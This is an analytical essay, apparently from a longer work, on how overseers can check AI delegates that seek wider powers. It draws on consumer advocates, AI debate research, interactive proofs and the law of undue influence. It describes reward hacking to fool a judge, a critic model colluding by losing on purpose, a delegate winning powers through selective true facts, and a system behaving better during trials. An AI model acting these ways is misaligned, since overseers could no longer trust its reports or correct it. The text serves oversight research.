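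Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, examined 1,349 reviews of electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed companies a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower than in states without one, after adjustment for other differences. The average allowed return was 13.5%. The reduction cost the average company $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. A typical advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a yearly budget of $1 million to $2 million.

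In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois utility commission to let it collect an extra $337 million a year from customers and to allow a return of 11%. The state's consumer advocate hired an expert who used a different method to argue for a much lower return. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The commission chose 10.045% and acknowledged the value of the advocate's approach.

The advocates in the study had a right to see everything that companies filed in a rate case, and could appeal to state courts. The commission had to base its decision on the evidence before it or risk losing the appeal. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about private contacts relied on factual support in the record, which is a problem when a delegate supplies most of that record. A rival advocate can help by adding facts that the decider must address.

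An opponent can also affect what a delegate asks for. A company in a state with an advocate was 14 percentage points less likely to face a rate review in any given year. Fremeth and colleagues think these companies controlled their costs better or put off asking for increases. Fewer reviews may not always have helped consumers. Interest rates fell after the mid-1980s, so a company that avoided a review could keep a return set when interest rates were higher.

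States did not adopt advocates at random, so it is hard to be sure of the cause. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for politics, interest rates and lasting differences between states, and used another statistical method to deal with hidden causes. But 16 states created their advocates before 1980, so comparisons within a state over time depend on the other 17, most of which did so in the early 1980s.

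Lower returns also don't necessarily mean better regulation, because a company that earns too little may invest too little. Household prices fell relative to business prices, perhaps because most advocates are appointed by elected politicians, who need households' votes. A rival advocate has its own interests too, and may leave some of the public unrepresented.

Five states had no consumer advocate, according to NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022). NARUC, the national association of utility regulators, notes that states designed the role for formal proceedings such as rate cases and mergers. Advocates have less opportunity to answer what a company tells officials outside those proceedings, and an AI delegate would probably do much of its persuading in everyday contact.

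### What an opponent needs

The surveillance court's amici and the consumer advocates both argue against a party that knows more than the decider, but the law treats them very differently:

| | Surveillance court amicus | Consumer advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to oppose | The court | The advocate |
| Issues | Those the court identifies | Any part of the rate review |
| Evidence | What the court considers relevant | Everything the company files |
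| Resources | Individual appointees, whom the court may pay | 10 to 15 staff on average |
| Right to appeal | None | Yes, to state courts |

No study has separated the effects of these features. Access to evidence probably matters most, because every theory that favours competition depends on it. A lawyer could have disputed the meaning of "relevant" in 2006 using only the statute, but would not have discovered the NSA's list of numbers without seeing how the agency used its database.

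Philadelphia's murder trials are also part of the case for giving the opponent resources, because public defenders with investigators did better than appointed lawyers who worked mostly alone. A right to appeal gives the decider a reason to answer an opponent it might otherwise ignore. Nemeth's experiments support the view that sincerity matters, but consumer advocates still seem to make a difference even though they are paid to take a side. A permanent job defending one group may make them committed enough, or good evidence may make up for weak commitment.

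All these opponents faced people of roughly their own ability. An AI delegate might make about 111,000 claims a year to a committee of 12. To keep up, 15 staff would each have to check around 30 a day, which would leave them little time to build their own case unless they had AI systems to help.

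## Using one AI system to argue against another

A second AI system could check a delegate's claims far faster than people could, and could also argue against the delegate. The best-developed plan is *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. In experiments, debate has helped human judges most when they could check part of what the debaters said. It helps much less with questions of value, which are part of any decision about a mandate.

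### How a debate works

Both systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues meant this mainly for training AI systems. Developers would reward the systems for winning, and if honest answers won, the systems would learn to answer honestly even without a debate. An overseer could also hold debates about actual decisions.

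The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of the story, while the opponent can choose which part to attack. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one system has written a long change to a computer program:

1. The second system claims that one function in the new code gives the wrong value for a certain input.
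2. The first system traces the calculation step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The second disputes a single step, which relies on code from an outside library.
4. The first cites the library's documentation.
5. The second replies that the version in use differs from that documentation.

The judge now only has to look up which version is in use, and never has to understand the program.

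In AI debate, one exposed flaw should be enough to lose, even though a speaker in an ordinary debate can lose a point and still win. Otherwise, a liar could keep switching to new arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find this rule unnatural and go on believing a speaker's more moving points.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. The honest program argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when its opponent could change its false digit during the debate instead of having to commit to one at the start.

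### What the mathematics promises

A weak judge can sometimes test a powerful speaker without an opponent, by asking random questions. Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. A *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* with little computing power that a statement is true. An honest prover must be able to succeed when the statement is true, and any prover must almost always fail when the statement is false.

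*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) explains this with graphs. A graph is a set of numbered points, some joined by lines, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one by coin toss, renumbers its points at random, shows the prover the result, and asks which graph it came from.

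If the graphs are different, the prover can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. With a new coin toss in each round, a false claim survives k rounds with probability 1 in 2^k, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. The prover's eloquence makes no difference, and the verifier never has to compare the graphs.

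The questions need to be random. Arora and Barak show that if the prover could predict all of them, the exchange could establish only what a written proof could.

Debate also lets an overseer check claims that would take too long to check by written proof. Suppose a delegate says that 20 of its 10,000 case files contain a serious error, when the true number is 100. To prove its figure in writing, it would have to take the overseer through every file. In a debate, it has to say how many of the 20 are in the first 5,000 files and how many are in the rest. Since the total is false, at least one of these figures is false too, and the opponent says which. The delegate then splits that half in the same way. After at most 14 steps they disagree about a single file, which is the only one the overseer has to read, though the opponent must have read them all. Irving and colleagues use the same method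 to count prime numbers.

In theory, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, even if the judge can do only quick calculations. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe it is much larger than the class of problems whose answers have short, checkable proofs. Interactive proofs with random questions can also settle any problem in PSPACE, so debate's advantage over them is practical. The opponent looks for the weak point, so nobody has to invent a random test for each new kind of claim.

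Both results require claims that people can state exactly, such as whether two graphs are isomorphic or whether a file contains a serious error under a written definition. The claim "This system deserves more discretion" has no such definition, so the judge has no final check to make. Irving and colleagues describe the mathematics as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with human judges.

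### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments used questions about short stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, people who had the story argued for different answers and quoted from it to a judge who couldn't read it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Earlier studies with shorter debates had found no benefit. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues explain their different result by the longer debates, the judges' freedom to ask questions, and their complete lack of access to the story.

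Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI systems debate questions about stories that the debaters could quote but the human judges hadn't read. Judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help, and they did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate with AI judges. On questions with no hidden text, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This may be because the judges had no quotations to check. An overseer who hasn't seen the delegate's files is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story, as long as the opposing AI can also quote from the files.

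Two later studies used judges who disagreed or were likely to be wrong at the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to assess claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject. In both studies the judges chose between two answers.

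| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, but guessing would have produced 50%, so Carro and colleagues' judges still made many mistakes.

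In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainly by protecting judges from bad advice. About half of the judges gave up a correct answer when a single adviser argued against it. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also found that discussing a debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. It might therefore be better for committee members to write down their verdicts separately after a debate and then count them. Asking how sure they were would also help, because judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

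An overseer can't assume that a delegate will be candid about its own powers, so an unreliable adviser is the more relevant comparison for debate. An adviser who is wrong half the time may be easy to beat, though. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people could consult an accurate AI model that chose its own answer, and more elaborate kinds of help did no better. The researchers also knew of no published test with human judges in which debate, or anything like it, had beaten a modern model giving its own answer. For ordinary questions, asking one good model may therefore be enough.

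### AI judges and debate as training

The evidence is weaker for having an AI system judge the debates, which busy legislators might want. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The strongest evidence for debate as a training method comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge (*reward hacking*), so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic,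 and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. If something similar holds outside mathematics, a developer could use debate to stop a delegate from learning to mislead its overseers.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs its criticisms kept getting longer, and it soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to 150 words. They think debate training will usually go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players. But the limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some errors, because they take more than 150 words to explain.

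### Arguments too tangled for anyone to find the flaw

A dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the false step. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered it in 2020 when they had people debate physics questions.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime, even if nobody can find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that the number is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none between X and its square root. At least one of these claims must be false, because every number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. But the honest debater can't say which one without finding a factor. It can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest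 debater could say the same about a long argument that was sound.

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the honest side can then win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the full argument may be far too long to write, and the purpose of debate was to avoid writing it out.

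*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the burden of proof on the side making the claim. That side, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other side, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If nobody can find the flaw, the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong, and it loses. In the example of the large number, the estimator could give each claim a probability of 50%, and the liar couldn't show that either figure was unreasonable.

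The method also rejects some true claims. It requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all of its 100 independent steps fails this test, because if each step is 99% certain instead of 100%, the conclusion is only 37% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the errors are on the safe side. A delegate that loses an argument for more power keeps its existing limits. Their proof concerns idealised debaters, and an early version had a mistake in its main theorem, which they have since corrected. It remains to be seen how well people or AI systems would follow the method in practice.

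### Finding an equal opponent with different interests

If judges favour the smoother speaker, debate becomes a contest of style. Irving and colleagues propose matching the two sides, because a much stronger debater can tell lies the other cannot refute. The easiest way is to use two copies of the same model, as Rahman, Carro and Kenton each did with their colleagues, so their results don't show what happens when a very able delegate faces a weaker critic. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight contest and found that debate worked best for a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

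Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did better with more persuasive debaters is encouraging, since both sides had become more persuasive. But evenly matched sides don't guarantee that the truth wins. Carro and colleagues had groups of three copies of one AI model discuss debates they had read. A copy that was alone in holding the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer. When the groups contained different models, lone wrong answers were given up more often than lone correct ones, though with groups of three this reversal could be due to chance.

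Two copies of the same model also share blind spots. If both believe the same false claim, neither will challenge it, and the judge will take it as agreed. They may also share interests. The rules reward each side only for beating the other, but two copies of a delegate might both prefer a world in which systems like them have more freedom, and the critic could lose on purpose. A critic with this preference might also argue badly without meaning to. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models defend a position better when they already lean towards it.

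A critic from another developer would reduce these risks, but it might be weaker than the delegate, and companies train their models on much of the same text. Overseers probably have to accept a somewhat weaker critic to get a more independent one. They could partly offset the weakness by giving the critic more time, more computing power and full access to the delegate's records.

### Facts and values in a request for more power

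The 2025 study of debaters' beliefs used subjective questions, including moral ones, so the researchers could count how often each side won but not how often the judge was right. The same problem would arise if a debate persuaded a committee that speed matters more than caution. Nobody could check a file or library version to find out whether the members' change of mind was a mistake.

Suppose the delegate that runs the benefits programme asks for the power to stop payments without a human's approval. Debate is well suited to establishing how many payments the delegate wrongly tried to stop last year, because the two sides can narrow their disagreement to a single case. Debate is less suited to predicting how many it would wrongly stop once nobody was checking, because that depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and a flaw could easily go unnoticed in a tangled argument. The overseers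 must still decide for themselves how many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable in return for faster decisions, though a debate can help them see consequences they had missed or contradictions with something they decided last year.

The overseers should set the standard before the debate begins, and ask the two systems only whether the delegate meets it. Otherwise a delegate that was losing on the facts could start arguing for a lower standard. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who shows that nobody can settle a question in the time available. If that happened in this debate, the overseers would keep requiring human approval, which would cause some delay if the delegate was safe.

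## Telling legitimate conviction from capture

An overseer who has heard her delegate's case, and perhaps a critic's reply, may come to agree with the delegate. The delegate may have taught her something true, or it may have steered her. She can't tell which by examining her own mind, because either way she has reasons for her new view and finds them convincing.

### How much a conviction proves

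Suppose the overseer of the benefits programme thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the delegate can safely stop payments without a human's approval. The delegate then convinces her that it can, using a long technical case she can't check. How much this should raise her estimate depends on how often the delegate would have convinced her if it had been wrong.

Say the delegate would convince her 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Out of 100 requests like this one, 30 would be safe and 70 unsafe. The delegate would convince her on 28.5 of the safe requests and 63 of the unsafe ones, so the fact that she is convinced raises the probability that a request is safe only from 0.30 to 28.5/91.5, or 0.31. If the delegate would convince her only 20% of the time when it is wrong, it would succeed on 14 unsafe requests instead of 63, and the probability would rise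 to 28.5/42.5, or 0.67.

The table compares an overseer who approves whenever she is convinced with one who ignores the argument and refuses every request.

| Chance that a wrong case convinces her | Probability of safety once she is convinced | Right decisions per 100 if she follows the argument | Right decisions per 100 if she ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 84.5 | 70 |
| 41% | 0.50 | 70 | 70 |
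| 90% | 0.31 | 35.5 | 70 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she does better to ignore the delegate when its wrong cases would convince her more than about 41% of the time. She learns more from a very persuasive delegate's failures than from its successes. If a delegate that wins 90% of its wrong cases fails to convince her, the probability of safety falls from 0.3 to about 0.18.

An overseer's conviction can still have value even if a delegate's eloquence produced it. A delegate that argued only for what it had good reason to believe would rarely convince her of something false. But she would then be relying on its honesty and competence instead of her own judgment of the argument.

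She could estimate the two rates by having the delegate argue for randomly chosen answers to questions that the testers can answer and she can't. Debate experiments with a single, unreliable adviser suggest that the results could vary widely. The judges' accuracy in Michael and colleagues' study implies that the advisers convinced them about 48 percentage points more often when right than when wrong. In Carro and colleagues' study the judges did no better than guessing, so if the advisers took each side equally often, being convinced was no evidence that the adviser was right. Rates from such tests may not hold for a request for more power, though, and a delegate might argue less well in a test than when it had something to gain.

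### Refusing to be moved

Some people respond to this problem by ignoring arguments they can't assess, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks they are often right to do so (*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, 2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that historians had the dates of the ancient world badly wrong. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, but then so did the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals.

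Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Several were almost as convincing, but their theories contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless on this subject and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind. This is sound Bayesian reasoning if false arguments convince him as often as true ones.

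He recommends this only within limits. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and resists persuasion mainly in unfamiliar fields notorious for deceptive arguments. He also accepts that this has a downside, because only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that a basic belief is wrong. He notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange.

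A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed compulsory sterilisation. The student had studied the legal and scientific arguments of the time and found them very convincing. The only justice to dissent, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Butler may have resisted a bad argument without being able to refute it, but the student also thought he was wrong about everything else, so his dissent is weak support for rejecting arguments one can't refute.

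Alexander could rely on the archaeologists, but an overseer of a programme that an AI system runs may have no independent experts to consult, or the experts may get their data from the system.

### Judging by the outcome

If the overseer doesn't want to ignore every argument she can't check, she needs another way to sort them, such as looking at what happened to policy. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) argues that researchers have mostly shown only that agencies' decisions correlated with what an industry wanted. Capture could explain that correlation, but so could the industry and the public wanting the same thing, or officials representing people with a fair claim on them.

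By Carpenter's standard, anyone who alleges capture should give a testable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Much of the usual evidence falls short of this. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

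The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes Congress has passed. This works when a bank has swayed its regulator, but in reverse capture, the delegate may have persuaded the legislature to change the statute. Overseers would then have to compare the new mandate with the old one, but a mandate can change for good reasons. Coglianese adds in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that whether people see capture depends on their values and on what they assume would have happened otherwise.

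### Judging by the method of persuasion

Philosophers of manipulation look at how the persuader influenced someone. On one common view, manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, while rational persuasion gives them reasons to weigh. Others, including Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly treats reluctance to disclose a method of influence as a warning sign. Robert Noggle (1996) argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator considers ideal.

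A purely factual case can pass all these tests and still mislead. Suppose the delegate tells the overseer that human reviewers overturned only 2% of its decisions to stop a payment, and that waiting for them delayed the other 98%. Both statements are true, but the delegate leaves out that most people in the 2% would have lost their homes without the payments. The overseer has reasoned about what she heard, and the delegate did nothing secretive except choose which facts to give her. On Noggle's account, the delegate hasn't manipulated her if it sincerely considered the omitted fact irrelevant.

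Michael Klenk's account seems to fit AI systems better. He thinks manipulators choose a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. A system whose training rewarded it for winning approval might argue this way without intending to deceive. But to apply the account, the overseer has to find out why the delegate chose the facts it presented. She could compare what it told her with everything in its records, if she has access to them and someone has time to look.

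### Judging by the source

Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence:

- **The experts' arguments.** A novice may not understand the evidence but can sometimes see that one expert keeps answering the other's points. Goldman admits that a quick, smooth answer may only show practice at debating.
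- **Agreement among other experts.** This counts only if they think for themselves. A guru's followers would believe him whether or not he was right, so a thousand of them add nothing to his word.
- **Credentials**, meaning what people who can judge expertise think of each expert.
- **Interests and biases.**
- **Track records.** Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the predicted day.

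If the delegate were superhumanly persuasive, comparing arguments would be of almost no use to its overseers. They would also need to be careful about counting how many experts agree, because many copies of one AI model should count as a single expert. The delegate has an obvious interest in a wider mandate, but it could still be right that it should have one.

A track record is the most promising of the five, because eloquence can't change whether a predicted eclipse happened. The overseer could ask the delegate to predict, before the year begins, how many of its decisions reviewers will overturn, but she would have to get the actual figures from someone other than the delegate. A good record under human supervision is also weaker evidence of how the delegate would behave without supervision.

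### Judging by the relationship

English courts have long dealt with people who willingly gave property to someone they trusted. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, vowed poverty and obedience, and given it about £7,000. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. She left in 1879 and later sued for the money the sisterhood had not yet spent. The judges found no deceit by the superior, Miss Skinner, who had used the money for charity. They still considered the gifts open to challenge, because Allcard had made them under strong influence and without independent advice. She lost only because she had waited about six years to sue.

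The House of Lords restated the law in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), which concerned wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts. A person who challenges a transaction normally has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. If she shows both, the other party has to produce evidence that she acted freely, for example that she had independent advice. The Lords also required a bank in such cases to take reasonable steps to make sure the wife understood the risk, normally by having a solicitor explain it to her without her husband present.

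This approach suits reverse capture because nobody has to find the flaw in the persuader's argument or prove bad intent. An overseer who gets most of her facts from a delegate depends on it, and any request by the delegate for wider powers calls for an explanation. The delegate's side would then have to justify the change, and the overseer would need advice from someone the delegate hadn't briefed.

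Independent advice has limits. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929), an elderly woman gave nearly all her property to her nephew after an independent lawyer had advised her. The court set the gift aside, partly because the lawyer hadn't known it was nearly everything she owned. An honest adviser to a legislature would be in the same position if the delegate held the records. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls also warned that someone may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another person's influence.

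### Federal judges who studied economics

We can try these tests on a real case. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) examined an economics course for American federal judges that the legal scholar Henry Manne founded in 1976. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. The course lasted at least two weeks, and classes sometimes ran from nine in the morning until ten at night. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. In 1980 the Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors and reported that some almost always had a case before a federal judge somewhere.

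Ash and colleagues measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, compared with those of judges who attended in other years. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so attenders should not have received different kinds of cases. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course was oversubscribed and places went to whoever applied first, so judges could not easily time their attendance to fit a change of mind. Ash and colleagues left judges who never attended out of the main comparison because they were already following different trends.

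After the course, appeal court judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also voted against labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often (standard errors 5 to 7 points). Trial judges became 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison (standard error 2.8). The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but for drug crimes it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Milton Friedman, who taught on the course, favoured legalising drugs.

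The result for the agencies is large, but there are reasons to doubt it. In three of four versions of the analysis, votes were already shifting in the years before the course, and Ash and colleagues can't rule out that some judges signed up because their views were changing. The effect also disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each vote instead of to each judge's year. Still, the pattern across several outcomes makes it likely that the course changed how some judges decided.

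The judges thought the course had taught them something. Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, considered the economists' views on race and social policy "Neanderthal", but said he had learned to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Anthony Alaimo said the course had made him "a much better judge". Such praise doesn't show whether the judges were legitimately convinced or captured, because captured judges would probably have said the same. Henry Butler, a former director, used to tell judges that if they were doing their jobs right, few of their results should change.

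By Carpenter's standard, capture is unproven. Policy moved in a direction many of the donors would have liked, and they had a motive. Manne recalled that he stressed antitrust law in letters to eleven corporations, and that ten of them each gave him $10,000 within weeks. But the effects on antitrust decisions were mostly too imprecise to interpret, and the donors had no obvious interest in longer prison sentences. There is no agreed measure of how strictly judges should have treated the agencies, and Ash and colleagues leave that judgment to the reader.

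The method of persuasion was mostly legitimate. The lecturers taught mainstream economics openly, and the judges had to work hard. The selection of material was less balanced. Paul Samuelson, a liberal economist, usually lectured on personal investment, according to Butler. George Priest, another instructor, recalled that the liberals were kept to unfamiliar topics, and remarked that a liberal who teaches supply and demand "is hardly dangerous". So even if everything the judges heard was true, they could still have received a one-sided picture of what economics implied for the law.

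The lecturers were eminent but their funders had cases in court, so the source looks both excellent and suspect. Ash and colleagues suggest that academic standards made the lecturers credible by obliging them to report whatever their analysis showed. The delegate in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model must likewise report its test result truthfully. A judge could know that a lecturer was biased and still be right to learn from him, even if doing so moved the judge's views, on average, in the direction the lecturer wanted.

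The relationship raises little concern. The judges had jobs for life, went home after a few weeks and heard lawyers for both sides in every later case. The organisers kept sending them material and invitations, but had far less control over them than the sisterhood had over its members.

### Where the tests disagree

The verdicts also differ for AI delegates. The table adds two hypothetical ones, both asking for wider powers. The honest delegate has a sound case, while the selective delegate uses only true facts to win an extension that turns out to do harm.

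| | Outcome | Method | Source | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' course | Capture unproven | Mostly passes | Mixed | Little concern |
| Honest delegate | Passes, but only later | Passes | Interested party | Needs independent advice |
| Selective delegate | Fails, but only later | Often passes | Interested party | Needs independent advice |

Tests of source and relationship give the same result for an honest delegate and a selective one, so they can only help an overseer decide when to look harder. Outcome tests can distinguish the two, but only after she has decided, when the new mandate may be hard to withdraw. Tests of method could distinguish them before she decides, provided she can see what the delegate left out.

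Relationship tests are therefore the easiest to apply before a decision, because they require only that she depends on the delegate and that it is asking for more power, and nobody is likely to dispute either fact. But they would not have detected most of what happened to the judges, who changed even though they depended on nobody.

### The case for listening to good arguments

A critic could object that this caution makes oversight arbitrary. An overseer who ignores an argument because she can't assess it falls back on her earlier belief, which may be only a prejudice. If one overseer starts with a 0.3 probability that a proposal is sound and another starts with 0.6, and both ignore the same excellent argument for it, the first may refuse it and the second approve it. People may also distrust clever arguments mainly when they dislike the conclusion.

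American courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency can't justify it. In 1993 Grady Jolly, one of the judges who had taken the economics course, used those words to reject an EPA order for a new water supply. Legislators don't have to meet this standard, but it's reasonable to expect people with power to be able to explain their decisions. Telling a delegate that its argument was too good is a poor explanation, and the delegate can't answer it.

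Refusing safe requests also harms people. In the example, 30 of every 100 requests are safe, and an overseer who never listens refuses all 30. If the delegate is right that human approval only slows payments down, people who need the money wait longer for no reason. As AI systems become more capable, their requests may be justified more often, and a fixed distrust of them would then do more harm.

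This objection partly confuses ignoring an argument with ignoring evidence. The calculation gives little weight to the overseer's feeling of conviction, but any claim in the argument that she can check still counts in full. She can also leave her refusal open to challenge by saying in advance what would change her mind.

She could run a limited trial. Suppose a safe delegate would always pass it and an unsafe one would pass 20% of the time. If she approved only those that passed, she would decide correctly in 86 cases out of 100, however eloquent the delegate was. She would have to accept some harm during the trial, and a system that recognised the trial might behave better than it would afterwards. A short trial would also be unlikely to reveal a rare but disastrous error, and she might have to judge that risk solely from arguments she can't check.
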